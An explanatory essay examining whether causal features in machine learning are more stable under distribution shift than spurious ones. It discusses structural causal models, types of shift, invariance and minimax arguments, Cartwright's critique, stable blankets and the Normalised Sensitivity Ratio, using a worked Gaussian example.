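# Do causal features shift less than spurious ones, and can that reveal causal structure without environment labels?

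## Causes, correlates and changing distributions

A predictive model in machine learning estimates one quantity, the target, from other measured quantities, the features. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), fits the model by minimising its average error on past data. ERM uses any correlation that reduces this error, whatever its cause, and this becomes a problem when the model is used in a different setting. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the classifier can do well in training by recognising the landscape, but it then fails on a cow photographed on a beach.

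A common hypothesis holds that features which cause the target keep their relation to it when the data change, while features that merely correlate with it do not. If so, it may be possible to find causes without running experiments, by gathering data from several places or periods and treating the relations that shift least as causal. A more ambitious version applies the same idea to a single merged dataset with no record of where each example came from. Judging either version requires a definition of "cause" that does not assume stability, and precision about what shifts.

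### A disease, its causes and its symptoms

Let the target Y be a diagnosis of lung cancer, an example from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026). Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and patients with the disease often lose a lot of weight. Age, occupational hazards and socio-economic status affect both who smokes and who gets the disease.

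A structural causal model writes such a story down as a list of assignments, one for each variable. Each assignment computes a variable from its direct causes and a random noise term that stands for everything else:

- smoking := f(age, occupation, noise)
- cancer := g(smoking, age, occupation, noise)
- weight loss := h(cancer, noise)

In the basic version, the noise terms are independent of one another. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause, or parent, to the variable it helps to set, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. The assignments run one way only. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, compares this to pushing a book across a desk. A harder push changes where the book ends up, but moving the book beforehand does not change the push. Similarly, a drug that restored patients' weight would not affect their tumours,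 while a campaign that stopped people smoking would prevent some tumours. An intervention replaces one or more assignments and leaves the others unchanged.

The conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes is its mechanism. Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the joint distribution of everything in the model:

P(V1, …, Vp) = P(V1 | parents of V1) × … × P(Vp | parents of Vp)

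Much of the later argument depends on this product, and especially on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, under which a change of distribution comes from a change in only a few of the factors.

Smoking is a causal feature, a direct cause of the target, cancer. Weight loss is a spurious feature because it helps predict cancer without causing it. It is also an anti-causal feature, since it is an effect of the target. Tobacco-stained fingers would be spurious because they share a cause with the cancer. Occupation becomes a hidden confounder if the hospital doesn't record it, and comparing smokers with non-smokers then mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of the jobs smokers tend to hold. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables are recorded. Smoke causes tumours through genetic mutations, so if the records included those mutations, smoking might no longer count as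 a direct cause.

Other authors define causal and spurious differently. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if one does not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Cho describes a convention that counts a correlation as causal if it holds in both training and test data, and as spurious otherwise. That convention makes the hypothesis that causal features shift less true by definition. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) avoids the word "spurious" on the ground that a correlation is not spurious when the target causes the feature. Only a definition based on the arrows in a causal graph leaves open whether weight loss is less stable than smoking.

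### Environments and kinds of shift

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, year, country or study, in which the data distribution is fixed. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the examples of data from ten countries and an economic time series divided into blocks of consecutive time points. It also distinguishes the environments in the data from the much larger set in which someone may later want to make predictions, such as all the other countries or all future economies. An environment label records which environment a data point came from. Pooled data combine several environments without their labels.

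Pooling is so routine that it often goes unnoticed. Arjovsky and colleagues point to the handwritten digits of the American standards institute NIST, which came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, a popular benchmark built from these digits, shuffled the data so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. This made the two sets comparable but discarded information about what is stable across writers. Their example of cow pictures illustrates the loss. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another have a green background, the difference is evidence that the background is unreliable. Merging equal numbers of pictures from each country without labels leaves only the average, 85%.

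Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of features and target, P(X, Y), differs between two environments. This distribution can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y), and the usual names for shifts indicate which factor has changed.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) alone. For example, a model trained on younger patients is applied to older ones, but patients with the same features still have the same risk. If P(Y|X) changes while P(X) does not, Butler and colleagues call this concept shift. Their example is a revised treatment protocol, after which the same features lead to a different outcome. Label shift is a change in P(Y) that leaves P(X|Y) the same, as when a disease is more common in one region but looks the same in every patient. "Label" here means the value of the target, not an environment label. The remaining case is a change in P(X|Y), which *Causal Transfer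 in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls conditional shift, as when the same tumour looks different on another scanner.

P(Y|X) can change even when P(X|Y) does not, so a feature with a stable mechanism can still be an unstable predictor. Suppose that 80% of people with some disease cough, and 10% of people without it. If 1% of the population has the disease, Bayes' rule gives a person with a cough about a 7% chance of having it. If 5% have the disease, the chance is about 30%. The disease produces coughs in the same way in both populations, so P(X|Y) is the same, but P(Y|X) is about four times as high in the second. Cho describes a model that learned to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms in the winter of 2021 and would overestimate the risk in the winter of 2024, when far fewer people had the disease.

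The mechanism that produces a symptom can also change. Butler and colleagues consider a health service that extends lung cancer screening to more age groups and to people who have never smoked. Doctors would catch some cancers earlier, when patients were less ill, so the average weight loss among diagnosed patients would change.

Identifying which part of a distribution changed does not explain why it changed. According to Butler and colleagues, a change in P(Y|X) can come from a changed mechanism, a changed distribution of a hidden confounder, or a change in who gets into the data. Suppose many smokers in one town also worked with asbestos, while hardly anyone in another town did. Smoking will predict lung cancer differently in the two towns, even though smoke and asbestos affect lungs the same way in both. Butler and colleagues also describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second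 hospital because the monitors there record the same patient differently. Investigators first reweight the training data to match the new P(X), but this barely helps, and the right remedy is to recalibrate the measurements.

The names for types of shift are not uniform, so it is safer to state which distribution changes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), for example, uses "concept shift" for a change in P(Y|X) when the features cause the target and for a change in P(X|Y) when the target causes the features.

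### What data from one distribution can settle

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) defines a causal question as identifiable if, given unlimited data, every model that satisfies the stated assumptions and produces the observed distribution gives the same answer. If two of these models disagree, a larger sample cannot settle the question, because it only improves the estimate of the distribution, and both models already produce that distribution.

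The joint distribution of two variables doesn't always reveal which one causes the other. In the following two models, N(0, v) denotes an independent draw from the Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance v. In the first, X = N(0, 1) and Y = X + N(0, 1), so X causes Y. In the second, Y = N(0, 2) and X = Y/2 + N(0, 1/2), so Y causes X. In both models X has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. These values fully determine the joint distribution of Gaussian variables with mean zero, so the two models produce the same distribution of data and differ only in what would happen under an intervention.

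With three variables, data can rule out some graphs. In the chain smoking → cancer → weight loss, smoking and weight loss are correlated, but they become independent once one knows whether the person has cancer. If smoking and weight loss both caused cancer instead, they would be independent in the whole population and generally dependent among people with the same diagnosis. Data can therefore distinguish these two graphs, but not the chain from its complete reversal or from a graph in which cancer causes both smoking and weight loss, because all three imply the same conditional independence. Statisticians call such a set of graphs a Markov equivalence class. Ni shows that, in a linear Gaussian chain of this form, intervening on the first variable changes the last one in the original graph but not in the other two. We know from common sense that weight loss doesn't make people take up smoking,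 but we have no such knowledge about most variables in a large dataset.

*Causal Structure Learning* (Squires and Uhler, 2022) describes two ways to identify a causal graph. One is to add data from interventions, and the other is to restrict the form of the mechanisms. For instance, if the relations are assumed to be linear with non-Gaussian noise, the reversed model no longer fits. Even for linear Gaussian models, assuming that all noise terms have equal variance is enough to identify the graph. But Ni points out that this assumption depends on the units of measurement. Recording weight loss in pounds instead of kilograms changes its noise variance but not the causal graph.

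Every identifiability result rests on an assumption of this kind. Even narrowing the graph down to its equivalence class usually requires faithfulness, the assumption that each independence in the data reflects the graph rather than two effects that happen to cancel out. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) argue in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that such assumptions are often untestable and that researchers choose among them largely by convention. They construct one model in which faithfulness holds but a similar assumption about partial correlations fails, and another in which the reverse is true. Researchers treat faithfulness as the baseline and have paid little attention to the partial-correlation assumption.

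### The running example

A small model with one cause and one effect is enough to test most of the proposals for finding causes through stability:

- X1 = N(0, s)
- Y = X1 + N(0, 1)
- X2 = Y + N(0, t)

The three noise terms are independent. X1 causes the target Y, and X2 is an effect of Y. For example, X1 could be exposure to smoke, Y the severity of the disease and X2 weight loss. The variances s and t both start at 1. A new environment may change s, which changes the distribution of X1, or t, which changes the mechanism of X2, but the mechanism of Y stays the same. The model adapts an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, in which X1 and the noise of Y share one variance and the noise of X2 has variance 1.

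At the starting values, all three noise variances are equal, so someone who knew this in advance could identify the graph from a single environment. The variances of X1, Y and X2 are 1, 2 and 3, so they increase along the causal order. Kugler and colleagues note that variance also tends to increase this way in commonly used benchmarks, and that the VarSortRegress algorithm exploits this. Changing the variables' units can remove both patterns, so a fair test of the stability idea must not rely on them.

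### Two separate questions

The hypothesis that causal features shift less than spurious ones is a claim about the world. It also suggests a method for finding causal structure without environment labels, but evidence for the claim is not evidence for the method, or vice versa.

The claim that causal features shift less rests on a result that Bühlmann traces to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. If no environment acts directly on the target Y or changes its mechanism, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is the same in every environment. The proof takes one line, but how often real environments meet the condition is an open question. The condition failed when doctors replaced the Sepsis-2 definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3. This changed the target itself, so no choice of features could have kept the relation it had to the old diagnosis.

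The minimal-shift criterion picks whatever shifts least and reports it as causal. It relies on the converse of Haavelmo's result, which according to Bühlmann nobody had considered until he, Peters and Meinshausen recently took it up. That all causes are stable does not imply that everything stable is a cause. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that a constant prediction, which uses no features, can also be stable, though it predicts very little. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) gives a starker case, in which the environments are all identical, the variables are jointly Gaussian, and every subset of the features passes the invariance test. Without environment labels, environments cannot be compared directly, and an impossibility result shows that in general pooled data alone cannot make up for the missing labels.

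Even when environments differ, a feature that is not a cause can remain stable across them. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom looks different in the two groups, while another happens to look the same. A model that uses only the causes of the disease is then invariant, but so is one that also uses the unchanged symptom, and the second model may well predict better. Selecting features only for stability gives no basis for excluding that symptom. Data from the first population alone also cannot show whether the symptom will look the same in the second.

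## Why a causal mechanism should stay fixed when the data change

The argument that causes are stable starts from the product of mechanisms. In the running example, X1 causes the target Y and Y causes X2, so the joint distribution is

P(X1, Y, X2) = P(X1) × P(Y | X1) × P(X2 | Y)

The same distribution also equals P(X2) × P(Y | X2) × P(X1 | Y), which follows the arrows backwards. Both products are equally valid algebraically, so any reason to expect P(Y | X1) to be more stable than P(Y | X2) has to come from an assumption about the world.

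### Mechanisms as separate parts of the world

The argument assumes that each mechanism is a separate process that can change without changing the others. A hospital that starts giving cancer patients high-calorie meals changes how much weight they lose, but not how smoke affects lungs. In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) state this as the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which a change in one mechanism has no effect on any other and provides no information about it.

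"Independent" here describes the mechanisms, not the variables. Smoking and cancer are strongly correlated, yet a tobacco tax can change who smokes without changing how smoke causes cancer. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) quotes the philosopher James Woodward's similar criterion that distinct mechanisms should be "changeable (in principle) independently of one another".

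If mechanisms are separate, an intervention on one variable Vi replaces one factor of the product. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives a formula for this, which in the notation used here is

P_new(V1, …, Vp) = P_new(Vi | parents of Vi) × the old P(Vj | parents of Vj) for every other variable Vj

Variables downstream of Vi receive different inputs but respond to them by the same rule as before. So unless someone intervenes on Y itself, the factor P(Y | parents of Y) is the same in the new product as in the old one, a result that goes back to Haavelmo.

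In the running example, suppose that t, the noise variance of X2, rises from 1 to 4. The best linear prediction of Y from X2 alone has slope Var(Y)/Var(X2) = (s + 1)/(s + 1 + t), which falls from 2/3 to 1/3, while the slope of Y on X1 stays at 1.

| Environment | Slope of Y on X1 alone | Slope of Y on X2 alone | Weights on X1 and X2 when a model uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, t = 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
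| s = 1, t = 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/5 and 1/5 |
| s = 4, t = 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

In the last row, only the distribution of the cause has changed, but this also changes how X2 predicts Y. The last column shows why comparing the coefficients of a model that uses every feature can fail to identify causes. When t changes, the weight on X1 also changes, because the model relies more on the cause when the effect is noisier. Haavelmo's result concerns only the distribution of Y given its direct causes.

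This stability also does not extend to indirect causes. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a model trained on hospital patients to predict who would die of pneumonia. The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because the hospital tended to send asthmatics straight to intensive care, but it would have been dangerous to use the model as intended, to decide whom to admit. Asthma influenced survival through the hospital's admission policy, so a different policy would change the relation. If the data had recorded who went to intensive care, the probability of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would have been stable across admission policies.

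### From autonomy to sparse mechanism shift

Economists discussed this idea long before machine learning researchers did, under the name of autonomy. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) cites Haavelmo's work of 1944 and treats autonomy, modularity and invariance as names for one principle. The principle matters in economics because governments often want to know the effect of an untried policy. An equation fitted to past data helps only if it still holds after the policy changes something else. Herbert Simon turned the idea into a test of causal order. As Perry and colleagues describe it, the true order is the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention.

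Woodward later treated invariance as a matter of degree. A generalisation can hold under some changes and fail under others, so it need not be either a universal law or an accident. A claim that a relation is stable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the changes under which it is supposed to hold.

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, present the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis as a consequence of independent mechanisms. If mechanisms do not influence one another, a change in one does not cause the others to change, so a difference between two distributions should typically come from only a few of them. They add that a learner that represents mechanisms separately would have to adapt only a few modules to a new environment, and would therefore need fewer examples. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and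 Representation Learning* (2024) contrasts this with a non-causal factorisation, where the whole model needs retraining.

In the running example, raising s from 1 to 4 changes one factor of the causal product, P(X1), but all three factors of the backward product. Raising t changes one causal factor and two backward ones. Methods that search for the causal graph by counting changed factors rely on this asymmetry.

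Independence alone does not imply that few mechanisms will change, though. A change in one mechanism does not cause changes in the others, but many could still change for unrelated reasons. Suppose two hospitals have ten mechanisms, and each differs between them independently with the same probability. If that probability is 10%, the hospitals will differ in one mechanism on average, and if it is 50%, in five. The mechanisms are equally independent in both cases, but only the first looks sparse. Hospitals with different patients, staff, equipment and record systems could easily be closer to the second.

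The formal versions of the hypothesis are also weaker than the word "sparse" suggests. Perry and colleagues require only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not, so the hypothesis would hold even if nine of ten mechanisms changed. They add that it is hard to verify and is not an established fact. Researchers often build it into their models as an assumption. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), for example, analyses social surveys with a prior that gives each mechanism only a small expected probability of shifting in a new domain.

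Another justification comes from compression and does not depend on how the world is divided into parts. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions about how to encode data, the factorisation with the sparsest shifts gives the best compression of data from several environments. This is a good reason to describe the data with that factorisation, but a short description can still wrongly predict the effects of interventions.

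### The worst-case guarantee

A stable relation is not automatically the best one to use for prediction. The main theoretical argument for using causes is a minimax theorem, which compares predictors by their loss in the worst environment they might meet. Let the loss be the average squared error. The theorem states that the predictor based on the direct causes of Y minimises

the largest value, over all environments e, of E_e[(Y − f(X))²]

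when the environments include arbitrarily strong interventions on the features. Bühlmann suggests reading this in reverse, as a way to think of causality itself as the solution to a worst-case prediction problem.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) states the premises. All direct causes of Y must be among the features. The new environment must differ from the old ones only through interventions on the features, so that the mechanism of Y stays the same. These interventions may be arbitrarily large.

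If Y equals a function of its causes plus noise, as in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020), no predictor has a lower worst-case loss than the causal one. The causal predictor's errors consist of the noise in Y, which interventions on the features do not change, so its loss is the same in every environment. When an intervention sets all the features independently of that noise, the features contain no information about it. Any other predictor's loss is then at least as high as the causal predictor's, even if it is lower in other environments.

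A single intervention of this kind is enough for the argument, so the shifts do not have to be unbounded. Christiansen and colleagues also show that Y may have hidden causes, as long as their effect on Y adds to that of the features and some intervention breaks the link between the hidden causes and the features. Learning the causal function from data is then a separate and harder problem.

In the running example, ordinary training at s = t = 1 gives the predictor (X1 + X2)/2. Its loss is (1 + t)/4, which is 0.5 in training. The causal predictor, X1, has a loss of 1 in every environment, so the ordinary predictor is better when t is below 3. At t = 4 the ordinary predictor's loss is 1.25, and at t = 100 it is about 25.

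If we knew that t would never exceed 4, the best worst-case predictor would be 0.8 × X1 + 0.2 × X2 rather than the causal one. Its loss would never exceed 0.8, but if the bound were wrong and t reached 100, its loss would be 4.64. The best weight on X2 goes to zero only as the bound on t goes to infinity. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor designed for a given set of interventions has a worst-case loss no higher than the causal predictor's if the real interventions belong to that set, but may do worse if they do not.

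So the theorem offers protection against severe shifts, but it gives no reason to expect the causal predictor to be more accurate at the next hospital, where the shift may be mild. Subbaswamy and colleagues likewise find a trade-off between stability and average performance, and in Nastl and Hardt's synthetic experiments, causal features predicted best only when the shift was strong.

### Are causal relations local?

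The premise that the mechanism of Y stays the same is the hardest to defend. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has long argued that causal relations are less general than scientists assume. *Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012) describes the causal principles that matter for policy as "both local and fragile". They are local because they depend on an underlying arrangement of institutions, habits and technology. She gives the example of three toasters on sale in Oxford, which do the same job but presumably differ inside. If even toasters do not share a structure, she argues, we need evidence before assuming that two societies do.

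Statistical relations can break down when governments use them to set policy, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976. People adapt their behaviour when the government changes its policy, so a relation estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

*Will Your Policy Work?* describes Cartwright's best-known case, class size. A randomised trial in Tennessee found that smaller classes improved several educational outcomes. In spring 1996, California passed a law to reduce class sizes, and by autumn it had widely done so. Outcomes generally did not improve, and some got worse. The state had created about 18,400 new classes, an increase of 28%, but lacked the teachers and rooms for them. Schools hired many poorly qualified teachers, held lessons in unsuitable places and took over space from other activities that help children learn.

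Because class size was randomised in Tennessee, its effect there was causal and not merely a correlation, yet it did not carry over to the other state. Nastl and Hardt cite the two states to explain why social scientists may not be surprised when causal predictors transfer badly. In a book that *Causal inference and random trials* (2013) quotes at length, Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie conclude more generally that "causal principles are not universal" and differ between places and times.

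Defenders of stable mechanisms can reply that the context is a cause the model left out. Good teachers and adequate rooms also affect learning. Suppose that a smaller class raises test scores by 10 points with a qualified teacher and has no effect otherwise. The average gain is then 9 points where 90% of classes have a qualified teacher and 6 points where 60% do. The average effect of class size differs between the two places even though class size and teacher quality together affect scores in the same way in both.

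Cartwright's own equation allows this reading. She writes the outcome as Y = a + bX + W, where X is the policy and W the contribution of other causes, and she insists that b is not a constant but stands for all the "support factors" without which the policy has no effect. *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity* makes the same point about effect sizes, which depend on how many people in a population have the necessary support factors. Perry and colleagues come close to the defenders' reply when they give "many unmeasured causes" as the reason that every mechanism shifts in some systems.

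Later evidence from California also fits the reply. Jepsen and Rivkin (2009) found that the share of teachers with little or no experience returned almost to its earlier level within a few years, and concluded that teaching quality suffered mainly in the first years of the programme. We would expect this if class size and teaching quality are separate causes and California had temporarily run short of good teachers.

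However, this reply applies only to an ideal dataset that contains every relevant cause. A real dataset may record class size but not teacher quality, and then class size has an unstable relation to the target even though it is a cause. The claim may also become impossible to refute, since one can attribute any unstable relation to an unmeasured cause. To make the claim testable, anyone who gives this reply has to name the missing cause and show that the relation becomes stable once the model includes it.

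Adding variables also helps less against fragility. In California, the policy itself caused the teacher shortage, which a trial in a limited number of schools would not have done. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) treats modularity as an approximation for this kind of reason. When the parts of a system adapt to one another, intervening on one mechanism can change another. Adaptation often takes time, as *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* points out for mental processes, so a mechanism may stay stable through a short study but not a long one.

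### Stable features that are not causes

As the skin cancer example showed, a stable relation need not be causal, even if every premise holds. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines a feature as stable if Y is independent of the environment given the feature, and describes such features as "often" direct causes. For an exception, suppose that only s changes in the running example, so that environments differ only in how much people smoke. The predictor (X1 + X2)/2 is then stable, although X2 is an effect of Y. It keeps the same weights in every environment and has a loss of 0.5, half that of the causal predictor.

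X2 gives a stable prediction only together with X1. On its own, X2 has a slope that rises from 2/3 to 5/6 when s goes from 1 to 4. Stability is therefore a property of sets of features, and whether weight loss is a stable feature depends on which other features the model uses.

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study a set called the stable blanket, which contains three kinds of features:

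- the direct causes of Y
- the direct effects of Y, except those whose mechanisms change between environments and those further downstream of such an effect
- the other direct causes of the effects that remain

The other causes of the effects are included because they help to interpret those effects. Dieting doesn't affect lung cancer, but it does explain weight loss, so a patient who has lost weight without dieting is more likely to be ill. Including dieting can also be necessary for stability. If people diet more in one town than in another, weight loss will predict cancer differently in the two towns unless the model also takes into account who is dieting.

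Kühne and colleagues prove that a predictor based on the stable blanket is at least as accurate as one based on the direct causes in every environment they allow. Their example is an insurer who prices car policies by the number of safety features and the colour of the car. A customer can get a lower premium by choosing another colour, without becoming less likely to make a claim. This is a reason to ignore features that people can manipulate, but not to ignore every feature that isn't a cause.

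Kühne and colleagues also tested the idea on a light tunnel, a physical device with a lamp and several sensors. The target depended on the reading of one infrared sensor, and the environments changed the readings of two sensors further along. Their method used data from three training environments, without a causal graph, and selected the lamp settings and two sensors at a middle position. This set was stable and predicted the target better than the lamp settings alone, even though the middle sensors do not cause the target. They suspect that a hidden confounder, such as background light, affects all the sensors.

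Requiring strict stability can also discard useful information. In one counterexample, the target is a fair coin flip with two effects, A and B. The mechanism of A changes between environments. B equals the target whenever A is 0, but differs from it with probability p when A is 1. Because A influences B, the stable blanket is empty, so the stable predictor always predicts 50% and has an average squared error of 0.25. Although the relation between B and the target shifts, a predictor that uses B has an error of at most p(1 − p) in every environment, or 0.09 if p is 10%.

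There can be several stable sets, so we need a further rule to choose among them. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) compares stable sets by their worst-case loss, and proves that the worst case occurs when the changing mechanism becomes a deterministic function of its causes. Sets are chosen this way for how well they predict, so the chosen set may well contain effects of the target.

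When the target causes the features, P(X|Y) may be the stable part of the distribution instead of P(Y|X). If a disease Y has a single symptom X, the two mechanisms are P(Y) and P(X|Y). Perry and colleagues prove that a change in either mechanism changes both P(X) and P(Y|X), unless two effects cancel out. The earlier cough example illustrates this result. The same asymmetry appears in the running example, where X2 has mean Y and variance t for patients with severity Y, however large s is.

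A stable P(X|Y) is still useful for prediction if we know how common the disease is in the new population. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability that a person with a cough is ill, without new data on who coughs.

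## What exactly is supposed to shift less

The claim that causal features shift less can refer to three quantities. The first is the feature's own distribution, P(X), which shifts if people near the new hospital smoke more or less than people near the old one. The second is the relation between feature and target, P(Y|X), which shifts if smokers near the two hospitals have different risks of cancer. The third is the loss of a predictor that uses the feature, which depends on both P(X) and P(Y|X). The argument from separate mechanisms supports only the claim about P(Y|X), and only when X contains all the direct causes. Several methods nevertheless measure P(X) or the loss, and the results are used as evidence about causes.

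### One change, measured three ways

In the running example, suppose s, the variance of X1, rises from 1 to 4 while t stays at 1. Exposure to smoke now varies more from person to person, but smoke causes disease and the disease causes weight loss as before.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new distribution is from an old one, and is zero if the two are identical. For Gaussian distributions with the same mean, it equals ½(r − 1 − ln r), where r is the new variance divided by the old. The table's values for P(Y|X) are divergences averaged over the new values of the feature.

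| Quantity | Cause X1 | Effect X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the feature | 1 → 4 | 3 → 6 |
| KL divergence of P(X) | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Slope of Y on the feature | 1 → 1 | 2/3 → 5/6 |
| KL divergence of P(Y\|X) | 0 | 0.14 |
| Loss of the predictor fitted at s = 1 | 1 → 1 | 2/3 → 1 |

A rule that picks the feature whose own distribution shifts least would pick X2, the effect. X2 inherits the change in X1 but adds its own noise, which dilutes that change. If only the distribution of X1 changes and the mechanism from X1 to X2 stays the same, the data-processing inequality guarantees that the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is no larger for X2 than for X1, so the rule can never favour the cause.

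The rule gives the right answer when t rises from 1 to 4 and s stays at 1. The distribution of X1 then does not change, while the variance of X2 again goes from 3 to 6. X2 has the same new distribution as in the previous case, so data on weight loss alone could not distinguish the two. But the relation between X2 and Y changes much more. The slope falls to 1/3, the KL divergence of P(Y|X2) is 0.65 instead of 0.14, and the loss of the old X2 predictor rises to 2 instead of 1.

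In some real data, the shifts in P(X) and P(Y|X) tended to grow together. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) compares them in Pipeline and ManyLabs1, two projects in which several research groups repeated the same experiments. Its measure of the shift in P(X) was generally an upper bound on its measure of the shift in P(Y|X). This is useful for judging how far a result might change at a new site where nobody has measured the outcome yet. It doesn't help to tell causes from effects, though, because both features in the table satisfy such a bound (0.81 is more than 0, and 0.15 is more than 0.14). The bound is also only an empirical regularity, and a change in t breaks it in the running example.

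Measured by loss, the effect is less stable, because the predictor based on X2 gets worse when s rises and the one based on X1 does not. But the two are still equally accurate after the change. The X2 predictor is less accurate only if s goes above 4, and at s = 10 its loss is about 1.67. For classifiers, the corresponding measure is the shift gap, the difference between a model's accuracy in its training domain and in a new one. A poor model can also have a small shift gap. Guessing between two classes by tossing a coin is 50% accurate in every domain, so its shift gap is zero.

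A predictor's loss can also change when the features' mechanisms stay the same. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) points out that when the target causes the features, the loss depends on P(Y) even if P(X|Y) is fixed. In the earlier cough example, a rule that classifies everyone with a cough as ill misclassifies 10.1% of people if 1% of the population has the disease, and 15% if half does. The paper proposes calculating the loss in every environment as if P(Y) were the same. The right correction therefore depends on the causal graph, which is what we are trying to find.

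### Matching the distributions of features

Some methods force P(X) to be stable rather than only measuring it. In domain adaptation, which prepares a model for a new environment, a common approach is to train a neural network so that its internal features have the same distribution in the old and new data. Arjovsky and colleagues object that this can enforce "the wrong type of invariance". In the running example, X1 has a stable relation to Y, but a method that requires equal distributions would have to reject or distort X1 when s changes.

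The paper also gives an example with a binary target that is positive in half of the old cases and 90% of the new ones. Nothing else differs, so the old classifier would still work. But if the features must have the same distribution in both environments, so must the predictions. A classifier that labels half of the old cases positive will then label half of the new ones positive, so it can be right about at most 60% of the new cases, while always predicting "positive" would be right about 90% of them. (The paper gives the maximum as 20% instead of 60%, which seems to be an arithmetic slip.)

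*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves more generally that equal feature distributions and a small error on the old data do not guarantee a small error on the new data, because P(X|Y) may have changed. When P(Y) differs between the two environments, any method that makes the feature distributions equal has a lower bound on its combined error on the old and new data.

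### The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio

*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou et al., 2026) applies the idea of stable features to models that have already been trained. Its hypothetical example is a hospital model that predicts readmission partly from the day of the week, because the hospital's weekend admissions happen to be more severe. The paper's Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR) is meant to distinguish a model's causal features from its spurious ones. It requires environment labels but not retraining.

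One environment, r, serves as the reference. For each feature j, the calculation has three steps:

1. In every other environment e, replace each data point's value of feature j with a random value from r, and leave the other features alone.
2. Average the absolute change in the model's prediction: CSR_j(e) = E|f(x with the new x_j) − f(x)|.
3. Compare these averages across environments: NSR_j = Var_e[CSR_j(e)] / (mean_e[CSR_j(e)])².

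A score near zero counts as evidence that the feature is causal. The reasoning is that if a feature has the same distribution everywhere, swapping in values from the reference has the same average effect everywhere.

The target does not appear in these formulas. If the model is linear, a swap changes the prediction by the feature's weight times the difference between the two values. The weight cancels in step 3, so the score depends only on the feature's distribution in each environment. NSR then measures the stability of P(X), not of P(Y|X), and a cause and an effect with the same distributions would get the same score.

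The paper's main theorem states that NSR is zero for causal features and positive for spurious ones. It assumes that:

- the causal features have the same Gaussian distribution in every environment, and the mechanism of the target is also the same
- the spurious features are linear functions of the causal ones plus noise, and each environment adds its own constant to all of them
- the model is linear and gives every feature a weight other than zero
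- there are at least three environments, and the others do not all differ from the reference by the same amount.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, which already include that causes do not shift and spurious features do. The condition on the weights is also odd, because in this setup the spurious features carry no information about the target beyond what the causes provide. A linear model fitted to unlimited data would therefore give them a weight of zero, and their NSR would be 0/0. The theorem applies only to models that give the spurious features nonzero weight, for instance because the training sample was small.

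Vlontzos and colleagues report several ways NSR fails. With two environments, each feature has only one comparison with the reference, so its variance is zero and every feature looks causal. Spurious features also look causal if the environments shift them by 0, 1 and −1 and the first is the reference, because the other two are both at distance 1 from it and the variance is again zero. In simulations, they measured how often a random spurious feature scored higher than a random causal one (the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance). The symmetric shifts gave 0.58, and 0.32 when the shifts were five times as large. Replacing −1 with −0.4 gave a perfect 1.00.

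Weak shifts are also a problem, because once they are small relative to a feature's ordinary variation, halving them makes the score about sixteen times smaller. A feature that mixes a cause with a little of a spurious signal is similarly hard to detect.

The most important limitation is that the causes' own distribution must not change. In the running example, let s be 1 in the reference environment and 4 and 9 in two others. NSR is then about 0.029 for the cause and 0.012 for the effect, so the effect looks more causal. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge that NSR can misclassify causes in such cases, and recommend first checking that the means of the supposed causes are similar across environments. But this check requires guessing which features are the causes.

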